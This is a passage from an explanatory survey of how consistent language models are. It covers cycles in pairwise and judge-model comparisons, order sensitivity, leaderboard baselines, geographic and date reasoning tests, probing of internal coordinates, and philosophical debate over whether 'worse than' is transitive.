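Transitivity scores are far higher than the other two, but for some models this is partly an effect of list order. Mistral 7B had no cycle in 95.1% of groups of summaries, yet it changed its judgement in two out of five pairs when the order changed, and it agreed with people only 63.6% of the time. On the search results, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, is even closer to the imaginary model that always picks the first item. Its transitivity was 92.5%, but it scored 55.5% on the swap test and only 39.4% on the negation test, which means that in about 61% of comparisons it chose the same passage as both the more relevant and the less relevant one.

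On the story events, Phi-3-mini had the highest transitivity of the ten models, 97.2%, and the lowest agreement with people, 60.2%. List order explains less here, because the model passed the swap test on 85.5% of pairs. Its answers seem to have followed a fairly stable order of events that was often wrong, which no consistency test can detect.

The swap score was a better guide to agreement with people. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo reword each question in ten ways and found that, for nearly every model and task, wordings with higher swap scores also produced more agreement with people. This makes sense, since answers that depend on the order of the items depend less on the items themselves.

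Cycles also cause problems for programs that rely on a model's comparisons. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, ranks 16 summaries with at most 49 comparisons instead of all 120, because it infers the rest by transitivity. Liu and colleagues ranked summaries this way and compared the results with human rankings. Phi-3-mini agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-3.5 on single pairs, but it was more transitive and its rankings were slightly closer to the human ones (a rank correlation of 0.339 against 0.335). They take this as a sign that transitivity helps, but the difference is tiny, and Mistral 7B, which was more transitive than either, produced the worst rankings of the five models tested (0.277).

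### Conditionals, contrapositives and chains

Comparisons are only one kind of related question. A *conditional* is a statement that if one thing is true, so is another, such as "if a number is divisible by six, it is even". Its *contrapositive* swaps the two halves and negates both: "if a number is not even, it is not divisible by six". The two statements are equivalent, so accepting one and rejecting the other is a contradiction. A transitive chain can also consist of statements that aren't comparisons. Someone who accepts that a golden retriever is a dog and that every dog is a mammal has to accept that a golden retriever is a mammal.

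The chance level differs here as well. Three yes-or-no answers about a chain can form eight patterns, and only one of them, yes to both premises and no to the conclusion, is a contradiction. Random answers therefore pass seven times out of eight, and a model that always answers no always passes. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), which introduces a set of such tests, gives each type an informativeness score, about 0.193 for a transitive chain and 1 for a statement and its negation. These scores match −log₂(7/8) and −log₂(1/2), the information gained by learning that an answer pattern has passed. By this measure, passing one negation test is as informative as passing about five chain tests. One way to address this is to count only the chains whose premises the model accepted, because random answers then fail half the time.

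ConsistencyBench, a 2026 test, covers conditionals, contrapositives, chains and other kinds of formal and everyday reasoning. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, the paper that introduces it, describes 1,904 questions in 493 sets of logically related questions and gives results for eighteen models. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, did best, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It answered 83.0% of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets. For all eighteen models, the gap between these two figures was between 36 and 57 percentage points.

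Ordinary errors could produce much of this gap. The sets contain 3.86 questions on average. If a model gets each question right with probability 0.83, independently of the others, it gets a whole set of that size right with probability 0.83^3.86, or about 49%. That is close to GPT-4.1's 46.7%. So if a set counts as consistent only when every answer in it is right, the result adds little to the fact that the model got about one question in six wrong. If consistent sets of wrong answers also count, random errors would leave more than 49% of sets consistent, and GPT-4.1's score would fall further below that level.

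Errors of this kind cannot explain the results of Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. They wrote 350 families of questions, each consisting of one question in five logically equivalent forms. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly. At that rate, all five answers would be right in about 95% of families, but the model was consistent in only 60.3%.

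GPT-5.4-mini's failures were concentrated in two kinds of rewriting. Consistency was 72.4% for contrapositives and 84.6% for double negations, against 94% to 100% for superficial changes of wording. Multiplying the first two figures gives 61%, so these rewritings alone could account for nearly all the inconsistent families. The model apparently had the relevant knowledge but misinterpreted the reworded questions. By contrast, o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, was consistent in 96.9% of families.

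*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* describes 3,200 groups of questions that test whether a model affirms premises in separate conversations and then denies what follows from them. Some groups concern classifications, such as dogs being mammals, and others require several steps of inference.

Existing tests of logical consistency have become too easy for the leading models, which already scored above 95% on them, according to *LogiConBench* (2026). The paper's own tests use generated lists of statements linked by logical rules. The hardest task is to list the consistent ways to label the statements true or false, and the best of 14 models got 34% exactly right. This task requires working out which combinations are possible, as in a logic puzzle. That is a different skill from not contradicting oneself, because a wrong solution need not conflict with the model's other answers.

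### Cycles among model judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, to rank models and to provide feedback in training. The judge typically sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls cycles in such judgements a "pervasive" problem. The frequency of these cycles depends greatly on the treatment of ties.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo judge the answers of three models at a time to 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a widely used test of instruction following. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. They also repeated the count without this rule, so that even the slightest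 preference decided the comparison.

| Judge and answers | Intransitive, with ties | Intransitive, without the tie rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, models far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, models closely matched | 8.45% | 2.86% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, models far apart | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, models closely matched | 20.87% | 1.99% |

If ties are allowed, each comparison has three possible results, so the three comparisons among A, B and C have 27 possible patterns. Fourteen of these break transitivity, but only two are cycles. The other twelve involve ties, for instance when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

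Such a pattern need not be a contradiction. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.52 and B to C with probability 0.52, both of which count as ties. In the usual statistical model of comparisons, the odds multiply, so the odds of A over C are (0.52/0.48)² = 1.17, a probability of 0.54, which counts as a win. The judge has used a single scale of quality, and the "violation" arises because small differences add up. The right-hand column is therefore the better measure of contradiction, and its figures are far below the 25% that coin flips would give.

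GPT-3.5 Turbo's low figures there are not evidence of good judgement. It favoured answers in one position so strongly that averaging its preferences over the two orders left most of them close to 0.5. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, then decided the comparisons. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, because ranking answers by length puts them in a consistent order.

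GPT-4 Turbo's intransitive judgements also occurred mostly on instructions where its verdicts changed with the order of the answers. When the models being compared were closely matched, it passed the swap test on all three pairs for 217 of the 805 instructions, and its judgements were intransitive for only one of these. They were intransitive for 67 of the other 588. The single case among the 217 shows that a judge can be intransitive without being sensitive to order.

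Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, report much higher rates. They looked for a violation anywhere in a group of four or five answers, which gives each group more chances to fail:

| Judge | Groups of four | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% |

Ties account for most of these violations as well. The researchers also recorded a tie whenever the judge changed its preference after a swap, so a tie often doesn't mean equal quality. Because these ties were included in the graph, a failed swap test could also lead to a failure of transitivity. When the researchers instead added up the judge's probabilities from the two orders, GPT-4o's violation rate for groups of four fell from 11.7% to 2.8%.

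More recent judges have the same weakness when the answers are hard to tell apart. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave thirteen models 650 questions with six answers each. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy version, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version. Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, making 30 judgements per question. The researchers recorded the share of pairs that failed the swap test and the smallest number of judgements that would have to change to produce a ranking, with ties allowed.

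| Judge | Pairs failing the swap test, easy | Pairs failing the swap test, hard | Changes needed, easy | Changes needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.41 | 8.87 |

The two measures overlap almost completely. No ranking can agree with both judgements about a pair that fails the swap test, so each such pair requires at least one change. On the hard answers, these pairs account for 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 of the 4.08 changes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 6.54 of the 6.70 for GPT-5-Chat. Very little intransitivity remains once a judge's two answers about each pair agree.

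People were also inconsistent on this test. When 20 graduate students judged a sample of 50 questions, 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard pairs failed the swap test, and the hard questions needed 6.52 changes on average. A different person judged each order, so the figures include ordinary disagreement between people, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to them.

More consistent judges were generally also more accurate. On 599 of the questions with known preferences, the number of changes needed to make a judge's answers consistent had a rank correlation of 0.88 with its error rate. Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini did not fit this pattern in 2024, but their transitivity scores came from asking about each pair in only one order.

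### Rankings that depend on the baseline

To save money, many leaderboards compare every model with a single baseline model and rank the models by how often they beat it. This works if the judge's preferences are transitive. If they form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, the choice of baseline can decide which model ranks first.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two thirds of the questions. A model's win rate against itself is 50%.

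| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 33% | 67% | C, A, B |
| B | 67% | 50% | 33% | A, B, C |
| C | 33% | 67% | 50% | B, C, A |

Each model comes first under one baseline and last under another.

A cycle like this can arise even when the judge is consistent. If there are three questions, and the judge ranks the answers A, B, C on the first, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third, the win rates are exactly those in the table. The cycle appears only when the three rankings are combined. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with questions in place of voters. A cycle on a leaderboard may therefore mean that different models are good at different things.

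Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles among 20 models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They found none when they averaged over both orders. When they instead drew one judgement at random for each comparison, Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

Rankings can depend on the baseline even without a full cycle. In the averaged results, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o won equally often against each other, but GPT-4 Turbo won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%. The two therefore tie if either is the baseline, but GPT-4 Turbo ranks higher if Claude 3 Opus is the baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, two of these rankings agreed on 61% of the places.

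Most of these changes probably involve models of similar strength. Xu and colleagues also compared every model with every other and estimated one overall strength for each. After they adjusted for the judge's bias towards long answers, their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.964 with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, compared with 0.950 for AlpacaEval, which uses a single baseline. So a single baseline can put models of similar strength in the wrong order and still get the broad order nearly right.

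## Geography

Geography is one of the best subjects for testing consistency because anyone can look up a latitude, unlike the quality of an answer to an instruction. Every place has a latitude and a longitude, so all true statements about "north of" and "east of" fit a single map. Twenty places make 190 pairs, or 380 "north of" questions if a researcher asks about each pair in both orders, and the twenty latitudes determine every answer. The researcher can also compare the model's answers with the real map to count errors as well as contradictions.

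The test has limits. East–west comparisons form a ranking only within a region that does not wrap round the globe, such as the United States. Directions over long distances are ambiguous. On an ordinary map, Philadelphia is just south of west from Rome, but the shortest flight there starts towards the northwest, because shortest routes on a globe bend towards the pole. "Near" has no sharp boundary and depends on the size of the things involved. Abzianidze, Zwarts and Winter (2023) found in *SpaceNLI* that "the school is opposite to the house" tends to rule out that the school is far from the house, while "Cindi is opposite to the cat" leaves open whether Cindi is far from the cat.

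### Cities, states and dates

Lin and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model's answers fit a single map. They asked twelve models about the relative positions of 20 US cities and of 51 states (presumably including Washington, D.C.). For every pair, in both orders, the model had to analyse the two positions and then choose whether one place was northeast, northwest, southeast or southwest of the other.

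Each answer makes two claims. "A is northeast of B" puts A both east and north of B. Lin and colleagues therefore draw two graphs, one for east–west and one for north–south, and check each for contradictions separately. To score a graph with *N* places, they rank the places by how many arrows point to each one and count the answers that disagree with this ranking:

inconsistency score = answers that disagree with the ranking ÷ (*N*(*N* − 1)/2).

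There are *N*(*N* − 1) questions, twice the score's denominator, so a score of 10% means that reversing 5% of the answers would remove every contradiction. The score is an upper bound because a better ranking than the one used may exist. A score of zero is exact because it means that one ranking fits all the answers.

Suppose a model gives the same answer whichever order a pair is presented in, for instance always "northeast". Its answers then imply both that A is east of B and that B is east of A. Any ranking disagrees with exactly one of these, so the model gets one disagreement per pair and a score of 100%. This is the highest possible score, because the best ranking never disagrees with more than half of the answers. Asking about each pair in both orders therefore detects a model that always picks the first item.

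A model that answers by coin flip scores slightly below 100% (lower is better), because the ranking is fitted to its answers and picks up some of the noise. By a rough calculation, it would score about 82% with 20 places and 89% with 51. The table shows these figures beside some of the results.

| Model | Cities, east–west | Cities, north–south | States, east–west | States, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
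| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| o4-mini | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 83.9% | 17.9% | 73.8% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.2% | 25.5% | 88.2% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite 16B | 82.4% | 59.4% | 89.7% | 68.5% |
| Coin flips (approximate) | 82% | 82% | 89% | 89% |

GPT-4o's answers about the cities contained no contradictions. Reversing about a dozen of its 2,550 east–west claims and two dozen of its north–south claims would have removed every contradiction from its answers about the states. A map that Lin and colleagues drew from its answers about the states looked much like the real one, with some places slightly out of position.

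The small models' east–west answers were about as inconsistent as coin flips, although their north–south answers were often much more consistent. Lin and colleagues attribute the east–west inconsistency to minus signs. Longitudes in the United States are negative, so a place at −82° lies east of one at −91°. Many models got such comparisons wrong, as they would if they ignored the minus signs.

A model that always ignored the minus sign would score 0%, because its answers would fit a mirror image of the country, with New York in the west and Los Angeles in the east. The high scores mean the models got the sign right on some questions and wrong on others.

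Other evidence suggests that full reversals are not the usual mistake. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025) tested models on short scenes, such as a journey along the shore of a lake. The most common wrong answer was 90 degrees from the correct direction for eleven models and the opposite direction for five others.

Size alone did not make models consistent. Qwen3-235B, one of the largest tested, scored 75% on both city graphs and about 79% on both state graphs. It did almost as badly on an invented map whose coordinates were in the prompt, but quite well on family relations. Its errors on the American graphs therefore seem to come more from the form of the task than from ignorance of geography.

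Questions about which of two works came out first, or which of two people was born first, gave similar results. Each set had 20 items. GPT-4o scored 4.2% on works of art and entertainment and 1.1% on recent figures such as Steve Jobs, but 13.7% on older figures such as the Norman writer Wace. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.7%, 1.1% and 9.5% on the same sets. Llama 3 8B scored between 24% and 27%, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite between 56% and 84%.

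Lin and colleagues read the models' replies and found several reasons for the contradictions. A model may date the same event differently in different conversations, which is a risk with people as obscure as Wace. Some models favour one answer, such as "before". When a question puts A first, others analyse B first and then fail to reverse the relation in the final answer.

### Maps and families described in the prompt

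A model can contradict itself about real cities because of poor knowledge or poor reasoning. To remove the effect of knowledge, Lin and colleagues also invented a map of 20 places and put all the necessary information in the prompt. They described the map in three ways: by every place's coordinates, by each place's distance and direction from one central place, and by a chain of steps from each place to the next.

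| Model | Coordinates | Relative to a central place | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% / 0.0% | 4.7% / 3.7% | 72.7% / 72.2% |
| o1-mini | 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.5% / 0.0% | 6.3% / 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 26.7% / 26.2% |
| o4-mini | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 3.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5% / 30.1% | 61.7% / 44.0% | 76.2% / 76.9% |

(The figures are for east–west and north–south.)

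The three prompts describe the same map but require different amounts of work. The model compares two numbers when given coordinates, but when given a chain, it must add up fourteen steps to compare the third place with the seventeenth, and a mistake in any step can reverse the answer. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to about 73%, close to the small models' scores. The models trained to reason at length, o1-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did much better.

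These percentages seem to be errors divided by the number of pairs, as before, because most of them come in steps of 1/190, not 1/380. If so, GPT-4o's 73% means that about 36% of its answers were wrong. Lin and colleagues define the score as a plain error rate when the prompt determines every answer, but by that definition GPT-4o would have got 73% of the answers wrong, which is worse than guessing.

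In the family tree, too, the relationships in the prompt determine all the others, so a wrong answer contradicts the prompt even if it is consistent with the model's other answers. The error rate was 2.0% for o4-mini, 8.8% for o1-mini, 9.8% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.7% for GPT-4o and 84.3% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Most of the mistakes involved in-laws or someone's gender.

In another test, the chain of steps itself contained a contradiction, and the prompt invited the model to report any contradiction. GPT-4o reported it in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. Models seem to need the same step-by-step calculation to notice an inconsistency as to avoid one.

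### Placing a city by its state

Models can also get the direction between two places wrong by relying on the regions that contain them, as people do. In one task in Stevens and Coupe's *Distortions in judged spatial relations* (1978), people drew the direction from one American city to another from memory. Most thought that Reno, Nevada, was east of San Diego, California, but it is to the west, because California slants so that its southern end lies further east than western Nevada.

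Stevens and Coupe proposed that people store the direction between two places only if both lie in the same larger unit, such as a state. For other pairs, people infer the direction from the states' relative positions and the cities' positions within them. Nevada is mostly east of California, so people wrongly place Reno east of San Diego. Tversky (1992), in *Distortions in Cognitive Maps*, recalls another of their examples, in which most people placed Portland, Maine, north of Portland, Oregon, although the Maine city is well to the south.

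In *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024) tested whether three models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B) judge the direction between two cities by the positions of the states, countries or continents they are in. They wrote 14 questions about the direction from one city to another and asked each ten times in separate conversations, requesting "just the direction, nothing else". In seven of the questions, relying on the positions of these larger regions would give the wrong answer.

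| Model | Misleading questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32.9% correct | 85.7% correct |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.7% correct | 85.7% correct |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.1% correct | 88.6% correct |

On San Diego and Reno, GPT-4 was right in two of ten attempts, GPT-3.5 in eight and Llama 2 in none. GPT-4 answered six of the other seven questions correctly every time, but never gave the right answer for New York to Quito. The positions of the continents may well have caused errors there, although Fulman and colleagues did not expect them to. South America lies mostly east of North America, and the most common wrong answer put Quito southeast of New York instead of southwest.

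The true directions in the misleading questions were also closer to due north, south, east or west, at an average of 12 degrees away compared with 19 for the other questions. Most wrong answers got the nearest of these directions right. This closeness cannot explain all the errors, though. All three models were right every time about the direction from Lisbon to New York, which is only 2 degrees from due west. The correct answer there fits the common idea that Europe lies south of the northern United States. The models were wrong every time about Rome to Philadelphia and Monaco to Chicago, where the directions are just as close to due west but the correct answers contradict that idea.

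Those two failures are less clear than they look, because the models usually answered "northwest", the direction in which the shortest route starts. No model scored a point on Portland, Oregon, to Toronto, but their answer, "northeast", is also the direction in which the shortest route starts. The shortest route does not explain the errors on San Diego to Reno, so that question is better evidence that models used the position of the state.

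A model that uses states to compare cities' longitudes can be consistently wrong. Suppose it ranks the states from west to east, orders cities by their states' ranks, and orders cities within a state by their own longitudes. This produces a single ranking of all the cities, so the model's judgements would never form a cycle or fail a swap test. But the model would always put Reno east of San Diego, although Reno is farther west.

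Contradictions appear when the rule supplies only some of the answers. Los Angeles is east of Reno, a fact that quizzes like because it is surprising. A model that has learned it might give these three answers:

- Reno is east of San Diego (from the positions of the states).
- San Diego is east of Los Angeles (from their positions within California).
- Los Angeles is east of Reno (from the quiz fact).

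The result is a cycle, and the first answer is the false one. A model can also contradict itself about just two cities. Fulman and colleagues report that GPT-4 could give the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and still give a direction that did not match them. They told the model to give only the direction, which left it no room to work out the answer, whereas Lin and colleagues asked for an analysis first. This difference may partly explain why GPT-4o did so well on the states a year later.

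People's mental maps are not fully consistent either. Tversky describes an experiment in which students on a university campus judged an ordinary building to be closer to a landmark than the landmark was to the building. These judgements fail the swap test, since the distance is the same both ways. Tversky expected the difference to disappear if someone answered both questions at once, and concluded that people do not seem to have a single coherent map of a place.

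### Wards in Britain

The wards of British cities, small areas that elect local councillors, appear in much less text than American cities do. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) used 506 wards to ask eight small models which direction one ward lies from another, whether two wards are close or far apart, whether they share a border, and which district contains them. They also combined these relations, as in "west of and bordering". The yes-or-no version has about 1.8 million questions, and the multiple-choice version has 115,000, each with three options.

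Their "consistency" score counts only the pairs in which the model answers both a question and its opposite correctly. Together with the accuracy, it shows how often a model contradicts itself. If the correct answers to a pair are one yes and one no, a model that gets exactly one of them right has given the same answer to both. The share of such pairs is

2 × (accuracy − paired accuracy),

provided that the accuracy figure covers both questions in each pair.

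| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Both right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct answer | 55.0% | 25.7% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | 61.6% | 40.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, direct answer | 48.0% | 10.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning first | 62.3% | 41.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, direct answer | 49.1% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, reasoning first | 56.1% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
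| Coin flips | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The three models that answered directly all had accuracy close to chance, but they differed in how often they gave the same answer to both questions in a pair (last column). Llama 3.1 did so slightly more often than chance, while Qwen3 1.7B did so almost every time, apparently regardless of the wards. Reasoning before answering raised all eight models' paired accuracy on the yes-or-no questions but lowered it on the multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 had the best multiple-choice result, with 71.7% of answers and 48.7% of pairs correct.

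Some of the models' apparent errors about distance arose because "close" is a vague word and the models applied it more strictly than the researchers did. Radouane and colleagues counted two wards as close if they were at most 47.76 kilometres apart, but did not tell the models this. From the models' yes-or-no answers, they estimated the threshold each model used, which was about 17 kilometres for Llama 3.1 and between 19 and 32 for most of the others. When the researchers marked the answers by each model's own threshold, Llama 3.1's accuracy on distance rose from 62.4% to 70.0%, and that of one version of Mistral 7B rose from 50.8% to 65.3%. In the multiple-choice version, where the options suggest a scale, most models used a threshold of around 44 kilometres.

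An unstable boundary like this could also lead to a real contradiction, with a model calling the same two wards close in one conversation and far apart in another. Directions and districts are not vague in this way. The small models did not perform better when the question included geometric measurements, or even a definition of "close".

### Directions around Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models only on routes to see whether the models would learn a map, whereas the tests above use questions about places. They took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and turned possible routes between them into lists of directions such as "north, east, east". The street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from slightly altered shortest routes,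 and some from random walks.

The models did very well by ordinary measures. Their next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The researchers could also read the current intersection from the models' internal states with 91% to 99% accuracy.

They then tested the models for consistency. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same onward routes are possible from there. A model is inconsistent if it allows a continuation after one route but not after the other. A perfect map scores 1. The models trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

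Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's answers by fitting streets to 6,400 of its routes, using real streets wherever possible. Some of the resulting streets were physically impossible, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and others needed flyovers across the streets below. Random errors did not explain this, because a map reconstructed from true routes with errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real Manhattan.

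The researchers created detours by sometimes replacing the model's choice at a turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest routes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

(Share of trips completed by legal turns, with the replacement chosen at random.)

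The shortest routes have about 38 turns on average, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of trips would include at least one (1 − 0.99^38 = 32%). The success rate fell by 30 points, so almost any detour was enough to make a trip fail.

The random-walk model, by contrast, coped with detours at half its turns, though its success rate dropped to 74% when three quarters were replaced. Detours made only the two models trained on shortest routes fail, although MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news article about the study, reports that all the navigation models failed. The impossible map also came from the random-walk model, so a model can imply a map that could not exist and still find its way reliably despite many detours.

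### Coordinates inside the model

Large language models do contain something like a map. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fed nearly 40,000 place names to models from the Llama 2 family and recorded their *activations*, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They then fitted a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates a coordinate as a weighted sum of these numbers:

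latitude ≈ *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ.

The *a*'s are the activations for the last token of the place's name, and the *w*'s are weights fitted on some of the places and tested on the rest. For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world and 86% for places in the United States, but only 36% for places in New York City. More complicated formulas did hardly any better.

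An accuracy of 91% leaves a typical error of about 30% of the spread (√0.09 = 0.3), which is too large to order Rome, New York and Madrid, whose latitudes lie within 1.5 degrees of each other. A model that just looked up its coordinates whenever someone asked for a direction would often get the order wrong, but always in the same way. Lookup alone therefore can't explain contradictions between majority answers, which must have another cause.

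The model may not use the coordinates when it answers. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The probe might even be deriving the coordinates from simpler information. If the model stored only which country each place is in, the probe could learn the position of every country and place each city at its country's centre. Such a model would make the mistake that Stevens and Coupe found in people.

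To check whether the model had learned positions and not just which country each place is in, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe without any places from one country and then tested it on that country. The predictions got worse but remained far better than chance. They put the places in roughly the right direction, though not at the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned positions. They also found single units in the model that track dates or places. When they fixed the value of one date unit in Llama 2 7B, the model changed the decade it gave for a famous song, film and book. This is direct evidence that the model uses its representation of dates, but it doesn't show the same for places.

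The stored position may also vary with the surrounding text. Asking for the coordinates made little difference to the probe's accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name reduced it considerably. A model might therefore use different estimates of the same city's position when answering two questions about it. Even a model with perfect coordinates still has to compare them, and the small models made mistakes with minus signs when doing so.

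Vafa and colleagues provide the clearest warning, since a probe could locate their models on the street map almost perfectly while the models' continuations contradicted each other. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap after training small models on the dates and positions themselves. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the states' positions rose from 27% to 96%, but its inconsistency score on questions about pairs of states stayed at 33%. Qwen2 7B's accuracy rose from 35% to 61%, and its inconsistency rose by 13 points to 42%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also contradicted itself about the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro, even though it could identify the hemisphere of each.

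## Moral judgements

Researchers have no answer key for questions such as whether disloyalty is worse than cruelty, but they can look for three kinds of contradiction in a model's moral judgements. Its answers to "which is worse?" may form a cycle, so that no ranking fits them. Its verdict on a case may change with a morally irrelevant detail, such as the order in which the question lists two acts. Its verdict may also conflict with a principle it has given, for example if it answers that lying is always wrong and later that a particular lie is acceptable.

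Each check depends on a moral assumption. For example, philosophers disagree about whether "worse than" has to be transitive, whereas "north of" has to be, because latitudes are numbers.

### Must "worse than" be transitive?

The best-known arguments against transitivity come from the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel, 2018) presents Rachels's example of 26 lives, A to Z, that differ only in the pain they contain. Life A has one year of excruciating agony. Life B has two years of slightly milder pain, C four years of slightly milder pain still, and so on. Life Z has 2²⁵ years (about 33.5 million) of pain no worse than a hangnail. To many people, A seems better than B because B's pain lasts twice as long and is only slightly milder. For the same reason, B seems better than C, and so on down to Z. Yet Z seems better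 than A, so the judgements form a cycle.

*Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* breaks the argument into three claims. The first is that any unpleasant experience is better than a slightly milder one that lasts much longer. The second is that a series of experiences leads from extreme pain to very mild discomfort. The third is that very mild discomfort for any length of time is better than extreme pain for a significant time. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve object that the argument is invalid because the series might never get down to mild discomfort if each reduction in pain were half the one before. Rachels's list avoids this problem by reaching the hangnail in 25 steps.

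John Broome holds that transitivity is a logical truth about comparatives. If "worse" means "bad to a greater degree", it is transitive for the same reason that "taller" is. Temkin replies that even if one sense of "better than" is logically transitive, another important relation between outcomes need not be. He thinks that some ideals are "essentially comparative", meaning that the value of an outcome depends on the alternatives. Outcome A could then have one value compared with B and another compared with C. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, denies that such dependence would undermine transitivity.

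Nebel defends transitivity by adding the same amount of ecstasy to all 26 lives, just enough to make A neutral overall. Each life still seems worse than the one before, and at some point, say at D, the lives become bad overall. Anything worse than a bad life is also bad, so Z is bad, and if A is worse than Z, A is bad too. But A was made neutral, so Nebel concludes that at least one of the comparisons in the cycle is mistaken. He tentatively likens the series to the ancient puzzle of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The row of villages, each near the next, has the same structure.

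Muñoz (2022) argues in *Sources of transitivity* that transitivity can fail even if values never change with context, provided that they have several dimensions that do not just add up. Condorcet's voting paradox shows how this can happen, with dimensions in place of voters. Suppose three acts rank A, B, C for harm, B, C, A for dishonesty and C, A, B for unfairness. Someone who calls an act worse when it ranks higher on most dimensions will judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Adding up scores for the three dimensions would avoid this cycle by putting the acts on a single scale. *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015) agrees with Temkin that transitivity conflicts with other value judgements that many people hold, but keeps transitivity in all of his cases except one involving infinity.

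A cycle in moral judgements is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than a cycle in judgements about cities, though it still shows that the model is not ranking the options on a single scale. None of these philosophical views would justify a ranking that changes when the same two acts appear in the opposite order.

### Sixty sets of moral comparisons

Wasson and colleagues tested for both problems in early 2026. They based their comparisons on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgement to a few distinct concerns, and used seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. For each principle, they used six one-sentence stories about someone violating it, sorted into six levels of severity based on earlier ratings by people. The most severe stories include a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care)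 and the US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

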